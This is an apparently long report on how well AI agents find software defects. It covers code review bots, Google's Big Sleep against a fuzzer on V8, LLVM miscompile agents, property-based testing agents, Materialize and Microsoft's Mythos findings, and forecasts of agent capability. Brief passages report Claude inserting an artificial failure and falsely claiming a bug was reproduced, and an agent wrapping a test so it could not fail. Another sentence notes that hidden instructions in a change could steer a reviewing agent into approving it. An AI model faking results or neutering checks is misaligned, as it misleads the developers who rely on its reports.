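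Developers complain mostly about comments that ignore context. One at Atlassian wrote that the AI "seems to think this is PHP code, it's Javascript". Another, who maintains a set of Jupyter software images, told CodeRabbit that its concern already had a ticket, and that they had earlier asked it to open an issue about the problem in the repository of Elyra, one of the tools involved. Such duplicates were rare, making up under 3% of the comments Lin's team studied, but they are irritating because a colleague would have remembered. Long exchanges with coding agents also take up time. In one that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it couldn't. SQLite's developers also get mistaken reports from strangers who ran an AI tool on the code.

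Others have found AI reviews worthwhile. An Atlassian developer said the tool caught a typo that could have broken a feature. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data, reported in February 2026 that his project had fixed more than 100 problems found by AI tools, including some that conventional analysers couldn't check for. *Vibe Coding* (2026) quotes him as adding that the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". His experience may differ from that of SQLite's developers partly because a maintainer who runs a tool can discard its false alarms before anyone else has to read them.

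### How old the evidence is

Most of these studies observed models that newer ones have since overtaken, and several couldn't tell which models they were observing.

| Study | Period | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | September 2023 to September 2025 | CodeRabbit, whose models changed over time |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | July 2025 for the comparison with people | RovoDev, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
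| Zhong and colleagues | 2022 to November 2025 | 16 tools, versions unknown |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | 2025 | 13 tools among the closed requests, versions unknown |
| Selvanayagam and Ghaleb | January 2024 to April 2026 | 12 products, versions unknown |
| He and colleagues | January 2024 to April 2026 | the company's review bots, versions unknown |

Recall depends heavily on the age of the model. In a test on known bugs, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that replacing Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Opus 5 raised the share caught from 47.7% to 71.9%. Developers' willingness to act on comments may improve more slowly, because even a better model can't always know what the developer intended. In Lin's data, invalid comments became a smaller share of rejections, while comments rejected because the developer had chosen the design on purpose became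 a larger share.

### Where one project's defects were

Two Linux programs for managing disks, libblockdev and UDisks, contain about 100,000 lines of C, and the older one dates from 2008. In early 2026 their developers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review all of the existing code. A developer checked each reported problem, and every fix then went through the projects' normal review.

The reviews reported 235 issues. The largest group, with 41, involved resource handling, mostly memory that the program failed to release. Faulty error handling was a close second, and corrections to spelling, grammar and documentation were third, with 27. Most of the memory leaks were in code that runs only after something has gone wrong, which ordinary tests seldom reach.

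One of these mistakes was a small error in how the code reported failed requests to a disk device. When a request fails, the system returns −1 and stores the reason in a separate variable. The code looked up the error message using the −1 instead of the stored reason, so it reported "operation not permitted" whatever the cause. A test that checked only whether the request failed would have passed. Another error message, about a disk of the wrong type, ended with the word "Success".

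These were real defects that years of human review, testing and static analysis had missed, but the developers judged none of them critical. The record omits the number of false alarms, so the review's precision can't be calculated. The developers ran the review repeatedly because the model stopped after reporting a certain number of problems. Each new run found fewer real defects, until false alarms and trivial remarks seemed to outnumber them.

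The wording of the request made a large difference. When asked simply to review UDisks, the model praised the project and reported no critical problems. When the developers asked it to review the code and report any bugs, it listed 16, three of them serious. It ignored the test code until they asked about it specifically, and then found many mistakes there too.

The developers also tried the model on a version of UDisks that they knew had two security flaws. Two functions failed to check whether the user had permission, which two experienced developers had missed when reviewing the original change. The model also missed the flaws in its first two reviews, which were general. When the developers asked it to focus on security in a third review, it found both, partly by comparing the functions with others in the same file that made the check. Braz's human reviewers similarly improved when told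 to focus on security. But the developers already knew what kind of flaw they wanted the model to find, and someone reviewing unfamiliar code would not know what to ask it to focus on.

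## AI agents searching for unknown defects in well-tested code

The UDisks developers could tell that the model's first two reviews had failed because they already knew about the two flaws. When the defects are unknown, nobody can tell how many a search missed, so these searches can't measure recall. They can still show whether AI finds real defects that years of testing and review missed.

In an early example, Google's Project Zero security research team reported that its AI system, Big Sleep, had found a vulnerability in SQLite that both SQLite's own tests and Google's public fuzzing service had missed (*From Naptime to Big Sleep*, 2024). The team called its results highly experimental and thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably do at least as well.

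Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) describes using AI to write fuzz targets, small programs that pass a fuzzer's generated inputs to the code under test. One of these targets exposed a flaw that had probably existed for two decades. Another found a new vulnerability in cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, in a function for which a person had already written a target. Google says this can happen because the same lines can behave differently under different settings.

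### Fuzzilli and Big Sleep on Chrome's V8

By 2026 Google was using both a fuzzer and an AI agent to search for bugs in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli, a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines, runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep, the AI agent, reads new changes once a day and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their reports through ClusterFuzz, which sorts crashes and files them in Chrome's bug tracker.

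Groß compared the two from April to September 2026, the first six months in which Big Sleep ran automatically. The winner depends on what he counted:

| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix, without duplicates | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep's lead in the top row comes partly from configuration and integration problems, which it reported in large numbers at first. In one case, a mechanism that should have blocked unsafe settings didn't work properly. Groß considers these reports legitimate but less relevant because they have little effect on users' security. Counting only vulnerabilities removes 78% of Big Sleep's reports and 44% of Fuzzilli's. Removing them makes sense for a security team, but anyone interested in correctness would want to keep many of them.

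The next filter removes 79% of Fuzzilli's vulnerability reports and 53% of Big Sleep's. It drops duplicates, reports of behaviour that the developers intended, and reports that never led to a change in the code. A fuzzer can reach one bug through many inputs, and ClusterFuzz sometimes fails to recognise that two crashes have the same cause. On 11 May, for example, it filed a Fuzzilli report and closed it later the same day because the test case no longer failed. Developers had probably fixed the bug in response to another report, and nobody had acted on this one. Counting every report marked as fixed would then have counted the same Fuzzilli bug twice, so Groß required a fix that referred to the report.

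He calls the final result roughly a tie, and a gap of eight between counts this small could easily be due to chance. He didn't compare costs because nobody has tuned either system to find bugs as cheaply as possible.

The two tools often found different bugs. Groß measured an overlap of 25% in the bug tracker, but he warns that this method tends to underestimate it. One likely reason is that developers fix a bug after one tool reports it, before the other can find it. He therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 to see which ones both tools could have found, and measured an overlap of about 60%. A substantial share could still be found by only one of the tools, and Groß recommends that software vendors use both.

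### Defects that only one method reaches

A fuzzer would probably miss a mechanism that fails to block an unsafe setting, because the failure causes no crash, but a model that reads the code can compare what the mechanism does with what it is meant to do.

Fuzzers also have trouble finding bugs that depend on timing or lie deep in the code. In a 2023 talk about Fuzzilli, Groß and Smith gave concurrency bugs, which involve several threads, as an example of what fuzzing seldom finds. *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller* (Nogikh and Wang, 2026) reports that Google's fuzzer for the Linux kernel has produced more than 14,000 findings since 2016. It still has trouble reaching code deep inside complicated parts of the kernel, even with an exact description of the kernel's interfaces and feedback on coverage. An input may have to meet several conditions in a row to reach that code, and random changes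 seldom meet them all. A language model can read the conditions and construct an input that meets them. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that, in a test on known Java vulnerabilities, a system combining language models with a fuzzer triggered 35 of the 46 that the fuzzer alone had missed.

Compilers allow a closer comparison because one engineer used both methods on the same code. A compiler translates a program into processor instructions, and a miscompile is a translation that changes what the program does. Checking for one is simple, since a tester can run the program before and after the compiler has processed it and compare the results.

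Lebar (2026), in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, describes building such a fuzzer in January 2026 with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The fuzzer tested one part of LLVM, a compiler framework that many programming languages use, and found five bugs in a few weeks. In May he tried again with newer models on Nvidia's compiler for graphics chips, this time without reading any of the fuzzer's code. He had 40 miscompiled programs after three days and about 80 a week later, though some probably shared a cause. The model rewrote the fuzzer after each find to keep it from hitting the same bug again.

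When fuzzing had slowed to taking hours to find each new bug, Lebar had Claude run 50 agents at a time to read LLVM's source code. The agents reported a bug every four minutes in the part for AMD's graphics chips, and almost two a minute in the part for x86 processors.

Those rates are based on reported bugs, however, and Lebar had checked only about a fifth of the x86 reports. Every failure the fuzzer found was a demonstrable miscompile, while the agents relied on their own judgement and were sometimes wrong. The bugs the agents found were also less severe on average.

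Lebar was alarmed by a report that LLVM could turn an atomic store into two ordinary ones. An atomic store writes a value in a single step, so that no other thread can read it half-written. Lebar estimates that splitting it is harmless about 99% of the time and corrupts data the rest of the time. Like SQLite's WAL-reset bug, this defect depends on another thread acting at the wrong moment. Lebar thinks a fuzzer would have had great difficulty finding it, and that a team affected by it might need months to trace the cause.

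The agents cost more than $10,000 in a few hours, compared with about $1,000 for a few days' work on the fuzzer with a similar model. Lebar would still choose the agents if he had the budget. Anthropic released a newer model the day after publication, and his early experiments suggested that the cost per medium or severe bug had fallen to about a fifth of its earlier level, with a very wide margin of error.

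Simply asking a model for difficult cases can do much worse. *Fuzzing The Gleam Compiler* (2026) describes giving a model past bug reports for Gleam, a small programming language, and telling it to think hard about more edge cases. The model found one bug for $20, and the programmer then built a fuzzer that generates whole Gleam programs. The model was guessing at failures from old reports, while Lebar's agents searched the code of the compiler they were testing.

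### An agent that writes its own rules

In property-based testing, a person normally has to come up with the rules that code should follow. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent on Claude that does this instead. It reads Python code, its documentation and the code that calls it, then proposes rules the code appears meant to follow. It turns each rule into a test and uses Hypothesis, a standard tool, to search for an input that breaks the rule.

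An AI agent found a bug in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work. The bug was in a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which produces only positive values. The agent wrote a test requiring every number to be positive, and the test failed. The function subtracted two nearly equal numbers, which can leave little except rounding error, and the result was sometimes below zero. The agent's proposed fix was wrong. The researchers rewrote the calculation in a form that reduced the error by nearly ten orders of magnitude, and NumPy's maintainers accepted the change.

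The agent based the rule on mathematics and the function's stated purpose, so it did not copy its expected answers from faulty code. Its instructions allow only rules that the documentation, the comments or other code support.

The agent also has to decide whether a failing test reveals a fault in the code or in the test itself, and whether a passing test checks anything worthwhile. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a test that at first could not fail because the agent had wrapped it in code that caught every error. On reflection, the agent noticed the problem and removed the wrapper, and the test then exposed a bug.

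For their main experiment, the researchers ran an agent using Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, on 100 Python packages. They picked 30 themselves and drew the other 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent examined 933 modules and wrote 984 bug reports, with at least one for 84% of the modules.

To find out how many reports were right, the researchers had the model score them all, discarded the lowest-scoring fifth and drew 50 at random from the rest. Two of the researchers judged each one separately:

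| Verdict on the 50 reports | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 56% | 42% to 70% |
| Real bug worth reporting to the maintainers | 32% | 19% to 45% |

The two judges often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and settled their differences by discussion. Experts may therefore disagree on whether a program is wrong even when they have a failing test. The share of real bugs among all 984 reports was probably below 56%, because the sample left out the reports that the model had rated worst.

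A stricter scoring system did much better. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score, 18 were real bugs and 17 were worth reporting. A team that read only those 21 reports would see few false alarms, but if about half of the 984 reports were real, it would miss more than 96% of the real bugs the agent found.

The agent cost $5.56 per report, or about $10 per real bug and $17 per bug worth reporting, not counting the time people spent checking the reports. In a later search of ten important packages, the researchers paid three experts to judge the severe reports, which took about an hour of review per bug. They dropped any report that one of the experts doubted and checked the rest again themselves before filing them. Checking a bug probably cost far more than the few dollars it took to find it.

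The researchers also reported five of the most interesting bugs from the main experiment to the packages' maintainers. One was the NumPy bug. Another was in a function that should split a collection of data into chunks but returned the first chunk every time. The agent had tested whether joining the chunks restored the original. A third bug gave every list the same fingerprint, although different lists should have different ones, and a fourth left out a closing bracket in colour-formatting code. The maintainers accepted patches for three of these four bugs, and the other patch was still awaiting a decision.

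The maintainers of python-dateutil, a library for handling dates, rejected the fifth report. The agent had found that a function for calculating Easter sometimes returned a date that wasn't a Sunday. The function can also use the older Julian calendar, and the maintainers said the results were intended, so even a rule that seems as safe as "Easter falls on a Sunday" didn't hold for this code. Maaz and colleagues consider this a basic limit, because only the maintainers know what their code is supposed to assume.

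### Hundreds of ordinary defects in a database

Felsing (2026), in *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, reports that since February 2026 the database company Materialize has found hundreds of valuable bugs that its extensive test suites had missed.

Felsing, a test engineer there, runs Claude separately on every source file, every pull request that is ready for review, and every change in the project's history. The runs on old changes found many additional bugs, because each change shows all the places the programmer had to alter together. When he sends the model back to a file, he lists the bugs already known there so it looks for others.

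He checks every report himself. For some, he runs a database query and sees a wrong answer or a crash. For others, he works with the model to extend one of the company's test frameworks until a test demonstrates the bug. These frameworks had missed the bugs, but they could detect them reliably once somebody knew where to look.

Felsing doesn't let the model confirm its own bug reports because it has made mistakes when checking them. In one case, Claude inserted an artificial failure that changed how the program ran, then claimed to have reproduced the bug. In another, it was ready to give up on a bug until Felsing spotted an error in its approach, and the bug proved real. In his limited comparison, a newer model found no more bugs than its predecessor but raised fewer false alarms because it traced more of the surrounding code.

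He doesn't say how many reports he dismissed, so the company's precision is unknown. He says the method won't necessarily find every serious bug, because source code and documentation seldom describe all the ways customers use a complex system. SQLite's WAL-reset bug was found partly because Tailscale used the database in an unusual way.

### Mythos at Microsoft

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair security flaws before attackers had similar tools. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes what happened when Microsoft used the model on a very large amount of code, drawing on internal Microsoft documents and a recording of a mid-May meeting at the company.

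About 50 Microsoft employees had access to Mythos. In April alone, the model found 90 bugs that Microsoft rated critical and 141 that it rated important in SharePoint, which organisations use to store and share documents. It found others in the first half of May. Since it began using Mythos, Microsoft had also found hundreds of critical or important bugs in other products, including Teams and Microsoft 365, most of which remained unpatched in mid-May. Engineers expected to work on SharePoint's most serious bugs into August before starting on roughly 300 moderate ones.

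Hans Andersen, an engineering manager, said of the bugs at the meeting, "They're not profound and exotic, but they're real." If he is right, Mythos's advantage here came more from thoroughness than from brilliance. People could have found these bugs by reading the code closely enough, but nobody had.

The backlog may be dangerous because attackers can combine several minor flaws into a serious one. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency who advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that four low-level flaws together can equal one of high severity. Microsoft replied that it has long considered such combinations when it assesses risk. Low-severity bugs don't appear in its documents, so the published figures probably omit many small defects.

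Microsoft released patches for more than 200 bugs in June and more than 600 in July, each a record. ProPublica treats these totals as a sign of a surge in bug discoveries, but they don't show how many of the bugs Mythos found.

### The missing denominator

Every figure in these records is a count of defects found, with no total to compare it to. Mythos found 231 serious bugs in SharePoint in April, which would be most of them if there were 300 but less than 5% if there were 5,000.

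Groß's comparison allows a rough estimate of the missing number, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, put them back, and later see how many of a second catch are marked. Two independent bug searches can serve as the two catches. The table applies this method to the 37 and 45 vulnerabilities in V8, on the assumption that "overlap" means the share of all distinct vulnerabilities that both tools could find.

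| | Overlap of 25% | Overlap of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 16 | 31 |
| Found by Fuzzilli only | 21 | 6 |
| Found by Big Sleep only | 29 | 14 |
| Estimated total, including those that neither found | 104 | 54 |
| Estimated number that neither found | 38 | 3 |

The two tools together may have missed between three and 38 vulnerabilities, depending on how much their findings overlapped, which Groß could only estimate within wide limits. The calculation also assumes that a bug that is easy for one tool to find is no more likely to be found by the other. If some bugs are easy for both, as seems likely, the true total is higher. The calculation excludes bugs that neither tool could ever find.

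Another approach is to keep searching until the tool stops finding bugs, but that may only show the limits of the tool. The maintainer of radare2, a toolkit for analysing compiled programs, fixed all the bugs that an OpenAI system had found in it early in 2026. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), his account under his online name, reports that Mythos found 372 more after he signed up for a free scanning service from Anthropic that autumn. Lebar stopped his agents on LLVM before the rate of new reports showed any sign of slowing, so that search can't be used to estimate a total either.

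### False alarms and human effort

The records also contain little information on false alarms. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it reported that the model and security contractors agreed on severity in 89% of 198 reports, but it gave no false-alarm rate. Schneier on Security criticised that omission and added that other models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible but nonexistent bugs in code that developers have already fixed.

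The radare2 reports are newer evidence on this point. The maintainer could test all 372 and saw no false positives. Anthropic's scanner builds the program, runs each suspected failure and checks it before sending a report, so its users see only the suspicions that pass. The false-positive figure matters most to a maintainer, but it doesn't include the suspicions the scanner threw away, and it is unclear how many of those were real bugs that were too hard to demonstrate. Such a filter could easily discard a race like the one in SQLite, which SQLite's own developers could trigger only by adding code to force the timing.

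Schneier also expects models to do worse on software unlike their training data, such as the code in medical devices and industrial controls. Most of the programs here are well-known open-source projects, which a model has probably seen many times. SharePoint is the main exception, since most of its source code isn't public. Mythos did well on it, which is some evidence against his view, although SharePoint is still a conventional business application.

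Most of the defects in the largest counts are security flaws, partly because attackers make them urgent and partly because many are easy to confirm. For example, a program that misuses memory often crashes when run under a checking tool. Anthropic points out that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, and a bug that makes a shop charge −10 would not be in the totals for V8, radare2 or Microsoft. The searches at Materialize and in the Python packages are better evidence about ordinary defects, but they are smaller, and the Python experiment used a model that newer ones have long since surpassed.

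None of these searches gave people the same task with comparable time or money. Radare2 has more than a million lines of code and is mainly one person's hobby, so Mythos had an easy standard to beat. Lebar's agents cost $10,000 to run for an afternoon, and a fair human comparison would be several compiler engineers paid to read LLVM full-time for weeks. The searches show that people had missed these defects, but people usually give code much less attention than they could.

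Curl is a harder case, because its developers have used audits, fuzzing, several static analysers and a large test suite for years. Even so, Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the project now receives many high-quality AI reports. Earlier ones were worthless, which led him to end the project's payments for bug reports in February. Many of the newer reports describe ordinary bugs that the reporter mistook for vulnerabilities, and several people often report the same bug because they ran the same tools. His team spends hours or days assessing each report, and longer on the better ones, whereas the fix is usually quick.

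## Arguments about the long run: will agents outdo people at small defects?

Curl's developers spend far longer assessing AI bug reports than fixing the bugs, so finding more defects is only one way agents could outperform people. Suppose a person and an agent review a change with ten defects. The person reads for an hour, while the agent costs almost nothing to run, but somebody then has to check every report.

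| | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5 | 12 |
| Real defects found, out of 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Recall | 40% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 50% |
| Real defects that the other missed | 1 | 3 |
| Human time per defect found, if checking a report takes 10 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Human time per defect found, if checking a report takes 30 minutes | 53 minutes | 60 minutes |

The agent finds a larger share of the defects than the person does, but a larger share of its reports are wrong. It is cheaper than the person only if checking a report takes less than 20 minutes. The experts who checked Claude's severe reports on Python packages needed about an hour per bug.

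Giving agents and people an hour of clock time each would also greatly favor the agents, because a team can run 50 of them at once. An equal budget would be fairer, but people did not get one in any of the searches for unknown defects.

To decide whether people should keep reviewing, a team needs to know how many defects only people would find. In this example, the person and the agent found seven defects between them, and one would have been missed without the person. An agent could beat people on recall, precision and cost and still miss defects that people would find.

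### The case for handing review to agents

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology argues that agents should take over mandatory review for most changes. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person must bear legal responsibility.

A human reviewer usually reads only the changed lines. An agent can take in the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function involved, then run the program, write a fix and test it. It also doesn't get tired. These advantages matter because many small defects depend on code far from the change, as when two discounts are in different files.

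Monperrus also argues from scale. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and their colleagues often wait more than a day for comments. Agents multiply the number of changes but not the number of reviewers. He expects people to respond by approving whatever looks correct, so changes would appear to have been reviewed without really being checked.

Monperrus's best argument is that as agents find more defects, fewer remain for a person to catch, but the person's time costs as much as before. In the example above, the human review takes 110 minutes, including the checking, and finds one defect that the agent missed. If the agent had found nine of the ten, the person would usually find nothing new. The reasoning is sound, but he claims that human review is already no longer worth its cost without giving figures for how many defects only people catch.

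His paper draws together earlier work and contains no new experiments. It relies heavily on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported in Python projects. GPT-4 solved about 1.7% of them in early tests, and the best agents solved more than 70% by late 2025, although the paper's introduction gives a figure above 80%. Each agent is given a description of the problem, so somebody has already noticed the defect, which is the difficult part of reviewing. An agent succeeds if its change passes the project's tests, but the repair can still be wrong, just as a program with full test coverage can be. The rapid rise in scores does show that agents have become much better at understanding large programs, which reviewers also need to do.

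There is less evidence on reviewing itself. Monperrus cites research in which AI reviewers found the same categories of defect as people, but a reviewer could do that while catching only one race condition in a hundred. He also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, whereas Sashiko can find a bug in one run and miss it in the next. Better support has appeared since he wrote in June 2026, notably Sashiko's 75.8% recall on kernel bugs that human reviewers had missed.

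He concedes that agents have a weakness that people lack. Someone could hide instructions in a proposed change that lead a reviewing agent to approve it, and nobody has a complete defence against this.

### Intent that nobody wrote down

Practitioners are divided on these questions. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* draws on a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, taken from 38,709 that the researchers collected. They used language models to label the arguments, then built a map of 67 causal claims, largely by hand. One contested claim is that fully automated review improves the quality and security of code. One writer credits CodeRabbit with catching about 82% of planted bugs, while another says automated review catches style problems but misses race conditions that appear under load.

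The complaint about races no longer holds as a general rule, because Lebar's agents found an atomic store that LLVM could split in two. The map records opinions, though, and the researchers warn that their sources over-represent early adopters and vendors.

Many practitioners worry that intent is lost when an agent writes a change. There may be no person who decided why the code works as it does, so a reviewer has to work out its purpose before judging whether the code fulfils it. This makes reviewing harder for both people and AI. People have an advantage only when they know something that isn't in the repository. The shop's owner may know that only the larger discount should apply, and the maintainers of python-dateutil knew that their Easter function was supposed to return some dates that weren't Sundays.

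Monperrus accepts the point and leaves to people the changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. He doesn't estimate what share of changes that is. It could be large, since the reviewing agent in Anthropic's test on logic bugs found nearly twice as many when it was told which rule the code broke.

An agent can also ask the shop's owner whether the two discounts should combine. The owner can answer in a sentence, and the project can save the answer for later reviews. An owner who had never considered the question would then have to decide. But every question takes up somebody's time, as a false alarm does, and the agent must first notice that there is something to ask.

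This human advantage may shrink even if models stop improving. A programmer can keep rules in their head while writing the code, but a person who delegates the work has to state at least some of them. If projects keep those instructions, future reviewers will have more to check the code against.

People may also get worse at reviewing. The practitioners' map includes a loop in which developers who write less code and read changes less carefully lose that skill. Agents might then overtake people partly because people's reviewing had declined. Nobody has tested this, and people still review agents' work. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. The researchers warn that such trends can reverse depending on whether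 the developer who ran the agent is counted as an independent reviewer.

### Blind spots that models share

If the same model writes the code and tests and also reviews them, one mistaken assumption can lead to faulty code, tests that expect the faulty behavior, and a review that misses the problem. Monperrus suggests using several independent agents, possibly built on different models, and approving a change only when they all agree.

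Adding reviewers helps less when they miss the same defects. Three reviewers with 54% recall would together catch 90% of defects if their misses were independent. But if all three are unable to detect the same 40% of defects, and each independently catches 90% of the rest, together they would catch only 60%. Each reviewer has 54% recall either way, so testing one alone can't distinguish the two cases.

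Data on repairs suggest that the overlap is large. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026), Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of agent software and model on 63 crashes in open-source programs. Automatic checks tested whether each patch compiled, passed the project's tests and stopped the crash. The team then read all 630 patches and found 145 that passed every check but were wrong.

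Those 145 patches involved only 34 of the 63 crashes. If wrong patches had been scattered at random, only about five crashes would have had none, but 29 did. Some crashes were probably hard for any programmer, and several of the ten combinations shared a model, so this clustering doesn't prove that similar training led to the same mistakes. Still, some of the mistakes were strikingly alike. In one case, many agents trusted a length that an attacker could set. In another, many restricted a dangerous feature that they should have disabled.

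The team had a model choose among patches from different agents, told only that all of them had passed the tests. Its choices matched or beat the best single agent, and comparing more than three patches brought no reliable gain. Choosing among patches can't help when all of them are wrong.

AI tools also overlap in the bugs they find. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports* quotes Torvalds warning people who report kernel bugs found with AI that "the chances are somebody else found it too."

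Adding a different method may find more bugs than adding a different model. Google's fuzzer and its AI agent each found bugs in V8 that the other missed. Running a program shows what the code does, even if every model has misread it. But this protects against a shared misunderstanding only if the expected result comes from somewhere other than the code.

The race condition in SQLite went unnoticed for 16 years, which suggests that people share blind spots too. The case for keeping a human reviewer therefore depends on whether a person and a model are less likely to miss the same defects than two models are. That seems likely while models learn from much the same code, but it needs to be tested by having people and several models review the same planted defects.

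### False alarms and responsibility

Requiring an agent to demonstrate each failure before reporting it, as Anthropic's scanner does, removes many false alarms but may discard real defects that are hard to trigger. A demonstration also can't show whether surprising behaviour is intended. As models and checks improve, false alarms that come from misreading code will therefore probably become rare, while those that come from not knowing what the code was meant to do will last longer.

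Another argument for human review is accountability, since nobody can discipline an agent that approves a change that harms customers. But a company can answer for an automated review just as it answers for its test suite, and a person's signature doesn't find a defect unless that person has read the code. Some practitioners believe that people review more carefully when they remain responsible for the result. If so, accountability helps people find more defects, but not necessarily more than agents find.

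### What the trend in task length shows

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve showing how a model's chance of success changes with task length. The time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

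That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it is up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that it doubles about every 3.6 months.

This supports some extrapolation, because finding a subtle defect often takes a lot of connected work. Tailscale's engineers spent months collecting evidence on their corrupted databases. An agent that can work usefully for days could read a whole subsystem, build a simulator for it and try thousands of timings. The growth rate also seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times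 as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

But METR's time-horizon trend doesn't measure defect detection. The longest tasks METR uses have checkable answers, so the agent starts with something to produce and the researchers can tell when it has succeeded. A reviewer starts without knowing whether a change contains a defect, and time horizons include no penalty for false alarms.

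The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard a small defect is to notice. Anyone who thinks of overflow can see the problem in Bloch's midpoint line within seconds, yet it stayed in Java's library for about nine years. Even among METR's software tasks, difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

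Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether undocumented behaviour is a mistake probably resembles these tasks in some ways, although a reviewer can usually get more evidence by running the code.

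Repeated tests on known defects are a better guide. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* reports that the overall rate of finding and repairing insecure code in its experiments rose from roughly 50% in October 2024 to between 75% and 80% in September 2025. The failure rate roughly halved in those eleven months. Sashiko's miss rate on old kernel bugs also fell by about half, from 46% to 24%, though its developers changed both the model and the process. If failures kept halving every year, the rate of finding and repairing insecure code would reach about 97% by late 2028.

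I don't expect the halving to continue that smoothly, because the remaining defects are the ones earlier models missed, and some of them can't be recognised without knowing what someone intended the code to do.

Even the simpler quantity, the time horizon, has been hard to forecast. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median time horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written in March, she called her forecasts much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

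Cotra's forecast can't be converted into the share of subtle defects that agents will find. A forecast about defects would have to specify the code, the budget, the tolerable rate of false alarms and the people agents are compared with. For example, one could ask whether, by the end of 2028, an agent with $100 per patch will find more planted defects than the kernel's maintainers, with at least half of its reports correct.

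### Will the defects run out?

Each repair leaves one fewer defect to find, so a long enough search might leave few for either people or agents. Linus Torvalds saw a hint of this in Linux in November 2026. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) quotes him relaying Alexei Starovoitov's report that fixes now arrive faster than new bug reports in BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small checked programs. Torvalds said this "sounds lovely if true" and thought most other areas hadn't reached that point.

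Three weeks later, the test version was still full of fixes as the release neared completion, according to González's *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (2026). TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* (2026) reports that Torvalds had called such loads the new normal in August.

Starovoitov's claim, even if correct, is about the backlog of reported bugs. It doesn't show how many unreported bugs remain, and a better tool may set off another surge of reports, as Mythos did for radare2.

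New code also brings new defects. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports 19,671 commits since the previous version, a record. AI probably wasn't the only cause. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, notes that developers also expect 7.4 to get long-term support, which gives them a reason to get their work into it.

Suppose each release adds a fixed number of defects, and tests, users and AI tools then find a fixed share of all the undiscovered ones. The number of undiscovered defects eventually settles at a level where each release adds as many as are then found.

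| Defects added per release | Share found per release | Undiscovered defects in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 900 |
| 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 300 | 50% | 300 |
| 900 | 50% | 900 |

If AI tools raised the share found from 10% to 50%, the project could add defects nine times as fast before it had as many left as it started with. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* found AI-written code about as likely to contain vulnerabilities as developers' code, so the number of defects added should grow roughly in proportion to the amount of code. On these assumptions, the gains from better searching would easily outweigh the added defects.

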